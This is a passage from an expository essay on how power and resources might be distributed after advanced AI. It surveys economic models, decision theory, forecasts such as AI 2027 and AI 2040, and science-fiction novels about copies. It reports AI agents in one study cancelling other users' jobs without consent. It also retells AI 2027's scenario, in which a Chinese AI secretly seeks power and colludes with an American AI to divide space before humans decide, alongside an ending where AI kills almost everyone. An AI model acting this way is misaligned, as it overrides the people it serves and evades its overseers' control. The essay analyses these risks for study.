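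A state could make support more secure by giving citizens some control over the machines themselves. A basic income gives them very little control, while shares in companies would give them votes as well as dividends. In the most extreme version, each citizen could own equipment with a switch that shuts it down, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be extremely dangerous if badly designed.

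### What happens when AI agents do the coordinating

Power-holders would probably leave much of their bargaining to AI agents, which do not yet coordinate well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested AI agents acting for 4 to 16 imaginary researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result on average. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not.

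Larger teams did worse partly because fewer agents acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per trial. These interventions usually coincided with better results for the group.

When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, which fits the case for a central authority. But in another of their tests, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full clinic, giving every agent clear instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% without a leader. In both tests, agents failed mostly because none of them took responsibility or followed through, so the results are better evidence of confusion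 than of selfishness. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) did find free-riding in reasoning models that played public goods games.

### Cooperation with agents far away

A lone ruler has no equals on Earth with whom to fund a consensus good, but he might have some elsewhere. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from the idea that the universe is probably so large that it contains many civilisations unable ever to affect one another. Some of their inhabitants may make decisions much as the ruler does. If he chooses to help with their aims, his choice is evidence that they will choose to help with his. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It extends the reasoning by which two copies of the same agent might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

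Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think it could persuade even a dictator to fund consensus goods. If he spends a dollar on copies of himself, distant agents who think like him probably buy copies of themselves, which he does not value. If he spends it on the consensus good, they probably do too, and he values that wherever it exists. The benefit depends on the ratio

correlated agents who share his consensus values ÷ correlated agents who share his idiosyncratic values

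In the three-good model, he would need a ratio above 5 billion. The correlation could be weak if there were enough such agents. If his choice changed each distant agent's chance of doing the same by only one percentage point, and none of them valued his copies, 500 billion of them would be enough. A universe of the size Oesterheld has in mind could contain far more.

A ruler would not gain by free-riding here. If he kept his money and hoped the others would pay, then by his own reasoning his choice would be evidence that they were keeping theirs too.

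The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people who think like the ruler would want different things. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose a ruler wants monuments to his religion, and his choice is evidence about a trillion agents who share his consensus values. If a billion of them also follow his religion, the larger group is only 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, and spending on monuments would be the better choice for him. The Forethought paper's three authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding go together.

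Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how quickly the benefits can disappear. In a simple version of one of his examples, there are two types of agent, each with one unit of resources, and each type's utility grows with the square root of what anyone spends on its aims. An agent believes that any other agent is of the opposite type with probability p. If everybody spends a fraction s on the opposite type's aims, each expects

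(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s

from a typical agent, compared with 1 − p if nobody cooperates. The best choice of s gives √((1 − p)² + p²). When p is one half, cooperation raises expected utility by 41%. When p is a quarter the gain is about 5%, and when p is a tenth it is 0.6%. As p falls, agents meet fewer partners who could help them, and it is also worth giving less to each partner.

The agents would also have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein objects that some weightings would leave certain agents worse off than without cooperation. A bargaining rule avoids this, but a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating among themselves, as nationalists on Earth might.

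This would affect a ruler only if he accepted a disputed theory of how to make decisions and cared about places he could never observe. A ruler who wanted only to live well would not care about those places. If he did cooperate, the beneficiaries might not be human, because the good he did would have to appeal to many kinds of alien and artificial minds.

### How many power-holders would be best

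Sharing power might matter mainly because it raises the chance that at least one unusual person holds some of it. In its post on moral diversity, Forethought models the conflict between idealists described earlier with three types of power-holder: rare altruists ("bodhisattvas"); rivals who want the same distant galaxies for something else; and "easygoers", who would be content with a pleasant Milky Way.

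Suppose that the power-holders auction off the universe. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, while the altruists and rivals buy the rest cheaply and divide it in proportion to their numbers. Suppose also that each of N power-holders has a probability p of being such an altruist and q of being a rival, independently of the others. The chance that there is at least one altruist or rival is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. If there is, each member of that group has a p/(p + q) chance of being an altruist, so this is also the share that altruists can expect to own. Multiplying the two gives their expected share of the distant galaxies:

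p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the first part is one half. The expected share is 0.01% with one power-holder, about 1% with 100, and about 43% with 10,000. It then levels off at 50%, though further power-holders still make the result more predictable.

Sharing power also raises the chance of including somebody who would ruin everything. Forethought calls such people destroyers. One might start a race into space that wasted most of its resources. Another might deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If each power-holder has a probability d of being a destroyer, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, the expected share becomes

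p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The table uses the same p and q as before and sets d at 1 in 100,000, within the range that Forethought guesses.

| Power-holders | Expected share without destroyers | Expected share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.002% |

With these numbers, the outcome is best with about 15,000 power-holders. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could destroy so much, because the others could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. It therefore gives this risk less weight than the benefits. It suggests that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and 1 million, given the chance of funding moral public goods and the value of arguing with equals.

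These figures depend heavily on guesses. To estimate how common the altruists are, Forethought multiplies the chance that a person is committed enough to doing good (0.1% to 50%), the chance that such a person reflects in the right way (10% to 50%) and the chance that they start from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought calls its rate for destroyers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, a wild guess. Forethought also leaves out some reasons to spread power more widely, such as the unfairness of a coup and the bad character of people who carry one out, and suspects that the true optimum is higher.

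Rivals may be far more common than altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 10,000 were altruistic in the relevant way, altruists would make up about 0.1% of people with roughly linear preferences. That implies that about a tenth of all people have such preferences, nearly all of them rivals. The altruists' expected share would then level off at 0.1% instead of 50%, and a handful of power-holders would be enough to reach most of it. Adding more power-holders would help mainly by making a deal over moral public goods possible.

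Forethought's main caveat is that power-holders in the model differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do. People who seize power together are usually much more alike. They may have worked for the same company or served the same president, and they trusted each other enough to plot. If 10,000 such people had only as much variety among them as 100 random people, the expected share would be about 1% instead of 43%. If 100 plotters had only as much variety as five random people, it would be 0.05%, hardly better than under a single ruler.

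The same problem affects the three power-holders at the beginning of this section. If they were old friends and one of them didn't care about strangers, the other two probably wouldn't either. Forethought expects the problem to be less serious when power passes to a broad class, such as everyone who owns capital.

### Threats

Actors who can bargain can also threaten one another. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources.

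Suppose Alice and Bob each own a galaxy that they value at 1, and Bob considers a galaxy full of cruelty to animals ten times as bad as his own galaxy is good. Alice demands half of Bob's galaxy and threatens to use a fifth of hers for such cruelty if he refuses. If she carried out the threat, she would lose 0.2 and he would lose the equivalent of 2. He would lose only 0.5 by agreeing, so he is tempted to give in. If Alice knew that Bob never gave in to threats, she would have nothing to gain by making one. But she might not believe this until she had committed herself to carrying out the threat, and then the animals would suffer.

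Threats could eliminate most of the value of a good future even if power-holders carried out few of them. If they used 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit used for threats did 100 times as much harm as a unit used well did good, the harm would slightly outweigh the good. People with good values might also lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat, because they would be less willing to make threats and more anxious to prevent the threatened harm.

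The risk of being used as hostages partly offsets the advantage strangers get from having several power-holders. A power-holder who loved humanity could pay for everyone's comfort, but a rival could then threaten to harm those people, because harming them would hurt that power-holder. If nobody with power cared about strangers, nobody would gain by threatening them.

Joint funding could also make threats easier. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that if a group can jointly pay for something all its members like, others can threaten it with something all its members dislike. They don't expect this to leave the group worse off overall, but it could be bad for people who care more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. Treutlein finds that when each side chooses its threats to strengthen its bargaining position, the agreement can leave someone worse off than if everyone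 had pursued their own aims.

Power-holders could try to ban threats by treaty, but those who expected to gain from threats would have a reason not to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would agree to such a ban or that it would last. They say little public research exists on threats, partly because writing about the subject might encourage people to make them.

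## How scenarios and fiction divide the resources

Most of the models described so far isolate one motive or one kind of bargain. Forecasters and novelists have imagined whole worlds, including who holds power, who receives the resources and what mechanism connects the two. A careful scenario can show that such a mechanism makes sense and what it would lead to, but not how likely it is. The result also depends on the writer's assumptions, such as whether property rights survive.

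### Copies made for work

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which nobody holds most of the power. Companies can emulate human brains cheaply, and the emulations, which he calls ems, do most of the work. An employer trains one em for a job and makes as many copies as are profitable. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, adds that employers would also copy whole teams that worked well together.

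All the ems copied from one human form a clan. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and so to copies of about 1,000 people. Everyone knows the members of each of these clans by a single name, such as "John". Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and the leading clans discriminate against ems from less common ones.

Each em gets very little of it. Suppose an em costs $1,000 a year to run and can earn $10,000. Any clan would gain by making another copy, but its rivals would make copies too, and the competition would drive wages down. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em, or about $4,000 in this example. Most ems are temporary copies that do a short task and then end, much like the workers in Shulman's superorganisms. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, as long as the ems respect human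 property.

In this world, a few people's copies could come to outnumber everyone else's even if nobody wants a galaxy full of copies. Suppose companies scan 1,000 people, of whom 990 allow at most 1,000 copies of themselves each and ten set no limit. If each of the ten starts with one em and doubles its clan every month, the ten clans will have about 10 million members after 20 months, compared with at most 990,000 for everyone else. After 30 months they will have more than 10 billion. Hanson expects the whole economy to double every few weeks, so there could be enough work for them.

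The character of the few people who are copied most would therefore matter a great deal. Hanson expects them to be smart, agreeable and religious workaholics, about as elite as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medallists. A critic on Econlib (2016) asked why employers wouldn't choose humble people with little private life who would serve without complaint. If employers did, the largest clans might never ask for a share of the wealth they produced, and their employers would keep it.

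Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that emulation will arrive before other kinds of AI are halfway to human-level abilities, which now looks wrong. AI agents took over much of programming in 2026, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI can do accounting more cheaply than an emulated accountant, no company has a commercial reason to copy the accountant.

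A power-holder could also prevent this world from developing. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though it would require close surveillance. A ruler with loyal AI could provide both the coordination and the surveillance. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson called competition one of the most robust things we can use to predict strange worlds, but it is much less useful for predicting a world in which one actor has no competitors left.

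### A single agent or a small committee

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how the first superintelligent AI might gain a lead so large that nobody could stop it. This could produce what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI, so who would receive the resources depends on the kind of singleton. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would leave people nothing, while a democratic world government might give everyone an equal share.

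Bostrom argued that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that companies could promise to share with everyone any profits above some enormous threshold. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing today, because it will probably never reach the threshold. But a company that did reach it might be too powerful to be held to the promise.

The forecast *AI 2027* describes in more detail how a few people might come to hold such power. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone and keep the universe for themselves. In the other, a leading American company slows down long enough to build a superintelligence that follows orders. Control then passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Each member can read the records of the others' conversations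 with the AI, which makes it hard for any of them to plot against the rest.

People outside the committee do well materially. By 2029, basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Many people become billionaires and some billionaires become trillionaires, though even the richest have less power than the few people who control the AI.

Meanwhile, two AI systems divide up space. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly tells the American one that it doesn't care about China and wants only to gather power, computers and certain kinds of information. The American AI gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI would let the Americans replace China's government in exchange for an extra few percent. If that meant 3% of 4 billion galaxies, it would gain 120 million galaxies.

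The American AI intends to fill its share with colonies of Americans and their allies. Four months earlier, the committee had discussed whether "everyone" meant all humans or just Americans, but had mostly avoided answering. The two AI systems therefore settle how much of space each side gets before any human has decided who should benefit. A real committee might make the same mistake, because it would always have something more urgent to discuss.

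*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee would give up its power. Some members might alert Congress if others plotted to end democracy, and power might then spread, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. Other members might hold on to power because they fear a more open government would discover their past crimes. In either case, *AI 2027* predicts that they would settle the matter among themselves in 2028, before the public noticed.

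Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the forecast by repeatedly asking what would happen next. This method can produce an unlikely story in which each step seems likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The forecasters acknowledge great uncertainty and say the ending with the committee relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

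### Dividing space by agreement

The same team's *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan is partly meant to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few countries and companies.

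According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each country would inspect the other's data centres. Citizens would receive an annual dividend, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Around 2040, aligned AI systems would take final control of dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders would continue to make everyday policy.

The epilogue of *AI 2040* proposes giving people claims on resources in space that they could keep or sell. A reader on the Alignment Forum estimated that each claim would cover about a ten-billionth of everything reachable. If 4 billion galaxies are reachable, that would be two-fifths of a galaxy. Owners could do almost anything with their share, but rules would forbid slavery and torture.

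If people could sell their claims, the rich might end up with most of the galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold many of them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The essay argues that someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Even the poorer person would live for an extremely long time, but the essay objects to a permanent difference based on how much wealth each person happened to have when AGI arrived.

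Perhaps few people would sell their claims. The reader who valued the claims doubted there was enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority. All the world's wealth today, around $500 trillion, comes to only $50,000 for each of 10 billion claims. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year might not sell at that price, although the buyers would also have grown richer by then.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* proposes either banning the sale of claims or giving out space in rounds. The first round would cover everything within 1,000 light years, and each later round would cover the next 1,000 light years outwards. The second round would cover seven times the volume of the first and the tenth 271 times, so a mistake in an early round would affect only a small part of the total.

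One reader of the essay replied that people could easily defeat the gradual scheme by cloning themselves. The writer suggested treating all the clones of one person as a single owner, so that cloning would not increase anyone's share. Under that rule a person could still use their share to support copies, but each new copy would leave less for the other copies.

Readers of *AI 2040* also disagreed about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. One supporter pointed out that agreeing to tolerate each other had ended many religious wars, and expected few settlers to keep exactly the same beliefs for thousands of years. Another reader replied that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that the practice might spread as people competed to look devout.

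All these proposals assume that legal claims would still be honored after superintelligence arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* calls this a failure of imagination. A reply defends the assumption as one possibility among several. It argues that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, and that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything, but that an AI that only followed its developer's written rules might well leave property rights in place.

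### Whether agreements would entrench dictators

An agreement that prevents a race might also make dictatorships permanent. One critic of plans like *AI 2040* argued in 2026 that if China received its own part of space and could do as it liked there, a dictator might hold power over everyone who ever lived in it, which the critic estimated could be as many as 10^52 people. Even if their lives were good, they would have no say in how they lived, and a treaty strong enough to prevent war would also prevent anyone from coming to help them.

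If countries agreed to share space in proportion to population, China's share would be about 17%, or nearly 700 million galaxies. If they raced for it instead, and a dictator had a 30% chance of winning and taking everything, dictators' expected share of the universe would be larger than under the deal. But a race might leave no dictators, whereas the deal would guarantee at least one dictator a share unless his own people removed him. Someone who cared most about avoiding permanent dictatorship anywhere might therefore prefer the race, despite the added danger of war or misaligned AI.

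The risk would be smaller if every person received a claim, as in the epilogue to *AI 2040*, because a dictator would own no more than any of his subjects. But he could order them to hand over their claims, and a ban on transfers would help only if somebody enforced it inside his territory.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", which would always be stronger than the colony it watched. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, creating vast amounts of suffering or setting off a disaster that could destroy the universe. The enforcer has to be nearby because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy.

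Beyond enforcing its rules, the nightwatchman would let colonists govern themselves. A dictator who followed those rules could therefore rule undisturbed, and because the nightwatchman would also prevent invasions, he would be safer than any dictator in history. A right to leave would help his subjects, but only if the rules included it from the start or people later agreed to add it. Forethought warns that bad rules could become permanent, and would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

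The same AI could supervise trades that involve copies. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl might look exactly like one full of hedonium. If Andy cheated, Earl might not find out for 2 million years, and by then Andy would have gained a great deal.

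### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving each person a simulated universe that continually adjusts to their wishes, to avoid having people compete for the same world. He thinks it is probably impossible to combine everyone's values without sacrificing somebody's interests. In a personal universe, someone who wanted to be a king could rule simulated subjects without troubling anyone else. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a compromise, and could separate later if it stopped working.

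Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of universes, or more than 100 for each person alive today. He also suggests running emulations of one person at different ages in separate universes, so some people might end up with many copies even though each original started with one universe.

Personal universes would suit people who mainly want certain experiences. They would not satisfy a conservationist who wants a real forest to survive, or a mother who wants her real son's company, which she could have only if he agreed to share a universe with her. Some people also want to control how others live, and Yampolskiy accepts that they might try to sabotage other people's universes or the physical world outside them.

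Yampolskiy would have a superintelligence run the computers, protect the physical world and allocate resources among the virtual universes, and he assumes that it is well aligned. He quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagined a singleton ruling the physical world while everyone else lived in virtual ones. The residents would have complete freedom inside their universes but no power over the machine that kept them alive.

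The proposal also depends on simulated people having no feelings. Yampolskiy suggests that they could be philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but experience nothing. If they did have feelings, anyone who chose to play a tyrant would have real victims, and the simulated people might greatly outnumber the people who controlled them.

### Three novels about copies

Hannu Rajaniemi's *The Quantum Thief* (2010) and its two sequels take place in a solar system partly ruled by the Founders, humans who gained power after companies and governments uploaded huge numbers of minds. Each Founder commands vast numbers of uploaded minds, called "gogols", including many copies of the Founder. A copy of the Founder Joséphine Pellegrini is called "a pellegrini".

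The Founders use their copies mainly as stewards, and having copies does not make them allies of one another. Pellegrini frees the thief Jean le Flambeur from prison because she needs a weapon against the other Founders. People can also trade copies of themselves. A warrior called Mieli lets Pellegrini copy her in return for permission to rescue the thief.

Inmates of the thief's prison have to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. One of them, the All-Defector, looks like each opponent's double and always defects. It would ruin anyone who cooperated because they expected their copy to do the same. An agent that favours its copies needs a reliable way to recognise them, as the earlier experiments with AI systems suggested.

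The novel's city on Mars, the Oubliette, shares its resources differently. Citizens use time as money. When their time runs out, their minds serve the city as machines for a while and then return to human bodies. Everybody does some of this unpleasant work, although a rich "millenniaire" can put it off for longer. But the city's freedom is partly an illusion. Although the same rule applies to every citizen, another version of Jean le Flambeur secretly holds the key to their private memories, which leaves him in control.

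A wish for copies can also be modest, as in Alastair Reynolds's *House of Suns* (2008). Abigail Gentian, an heiress, wants to see the galaxy rather than fill it, so she divides herself into 1,000 male and female clones who carry her memories. They travel around the galaxy for millions of years and meet every 200,000 years or so to exchange news and memories. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, there is one clone for every 100 million stars.

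The clones share memories but don't stay identical. Two of them fall in love, which the others disapprove of, and one secretly helps an enemy that is trying to destroy the family. Reynolds's plot isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows why a founder who planned for millions of years could not rely on a common origin and regular reunions to keep her copies loyal.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), uploaded people, known as Copies, have to buy their computing time. Even the fastest Copies run 17 times slower than ordinary people. The rich can afford the fastest computers, while poorer Copies run slower still and have reason to fear a rise in the price of computing. A Copy's standard of living therefore depends largely on how rich the original was.

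A man called Paul Durham offers rich Copies an escape from this market by selling them places in a simulated universe that, he claims, will keep running and growing after its computer is switched off. Two poorer Copies get in only as stowaways. Durham controls entry, so even unlimited resources go first to those who could pay for a place.

Durham also makes copies of himself for his experiments, but they keep changing their minds and shutting themselves down. A power-holder who planned to fill a galaxy with copies might face the same problem. Someone who wants to make a copy may not want to be one, and the copy would find this out only after waking up.

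Novelists need conflict, so they have more reason to write about treacherous clones than contented ones, and few would write about a ruler who made everyone comfortable without anything going wrong. The amount of betrayal in these books is therefore no evidence of how copies would behave.

The table compares the main scenarios and novels.

| World | Who holds power | Who receives resources | How | What the writer takes for granted |
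|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's ems | Competing clans, firms and cities | Mostly the 1,000 most productive clans, with little for each em | Work | Emulation arrives before human-level AI |
| Bostrom's singleton | One agency | Whoever the agency favours | Its own decision | Rivals cannot catch up |
| The Oversight Committee | 10 to 20 executives and officials | Everyone on Earth, then mostly Americans and their allies in space | Basic income and a bargain between two AIs | Alignment succeeds in time |
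| Tradable claims on space | Governments and aligned AI | Everyone at first, then perhaps the rich | Free claims, then sales | Property rights survive |
| Personal universes | The AI that runs the computers | Everyone | One simulation each | Simulated people feel nothing |
| Rajaniemi's Founders | A few rival Founders | The Founders and their copies | Command of uploaded minds | Most copies obey |
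| Reynolds's clones | No single ruler | One woman's 1,000 clones | Inherited wealth | Clones keep a common purpose for millions of years |
| Egan's Copies | No single ruler | Copies of rich people | Buying computing time | Living people respect the Copies' property |

### Copying by competition and copying by preference

Hanson's ems multiply because employers profit from them, whereas the Founders and Forethought's Earl have copies because they want them. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one may not be evidence for or against the other.

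Whether competition would multiply copies depends mostly on whether a copy produces more than it costs to run and whether anyone with enough power forbids copying. Hanson estimates that using temporary copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Companies already run many instances of the same AI model because customers pay for the work, whether or not the company or the model wants more minds of that kind. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best research AI for similar reasons, and the individual copies do not care whether they are shut down.

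None of this helps predict what a ruler without rivals would do. Such a ruler would not need copies to make money, so the profits of companies that run AI models are irrelevant. It could also forbid everyone else from making copies. The number of copies would depend on the ruler's vanity, its attitude to survival and to lives like its own, and how soon it felt it had enough. Experiments on how people and AI systems regard their duplicates are relevant, but they are still few and mostly hypothetical.

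Competition could still affect which preferences a later ruler had. Suppose ten actors start with equal resources in space. Nine of them grow by 1% a year, while the tenth sends out copies that make more copies and grows by 2%. After 1,000 years the tenth would have about 19,000 times as much as any of the others, and more than 99.9% of the total. If it then took control of the universe, the ruler would like making copies, even though nine of the ten original actors did not.

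Secure property rights would prevent this. If a nightwatchman kept each of the ten actors to its original tenth, the one that liked copies could fill only its own tenth with them.
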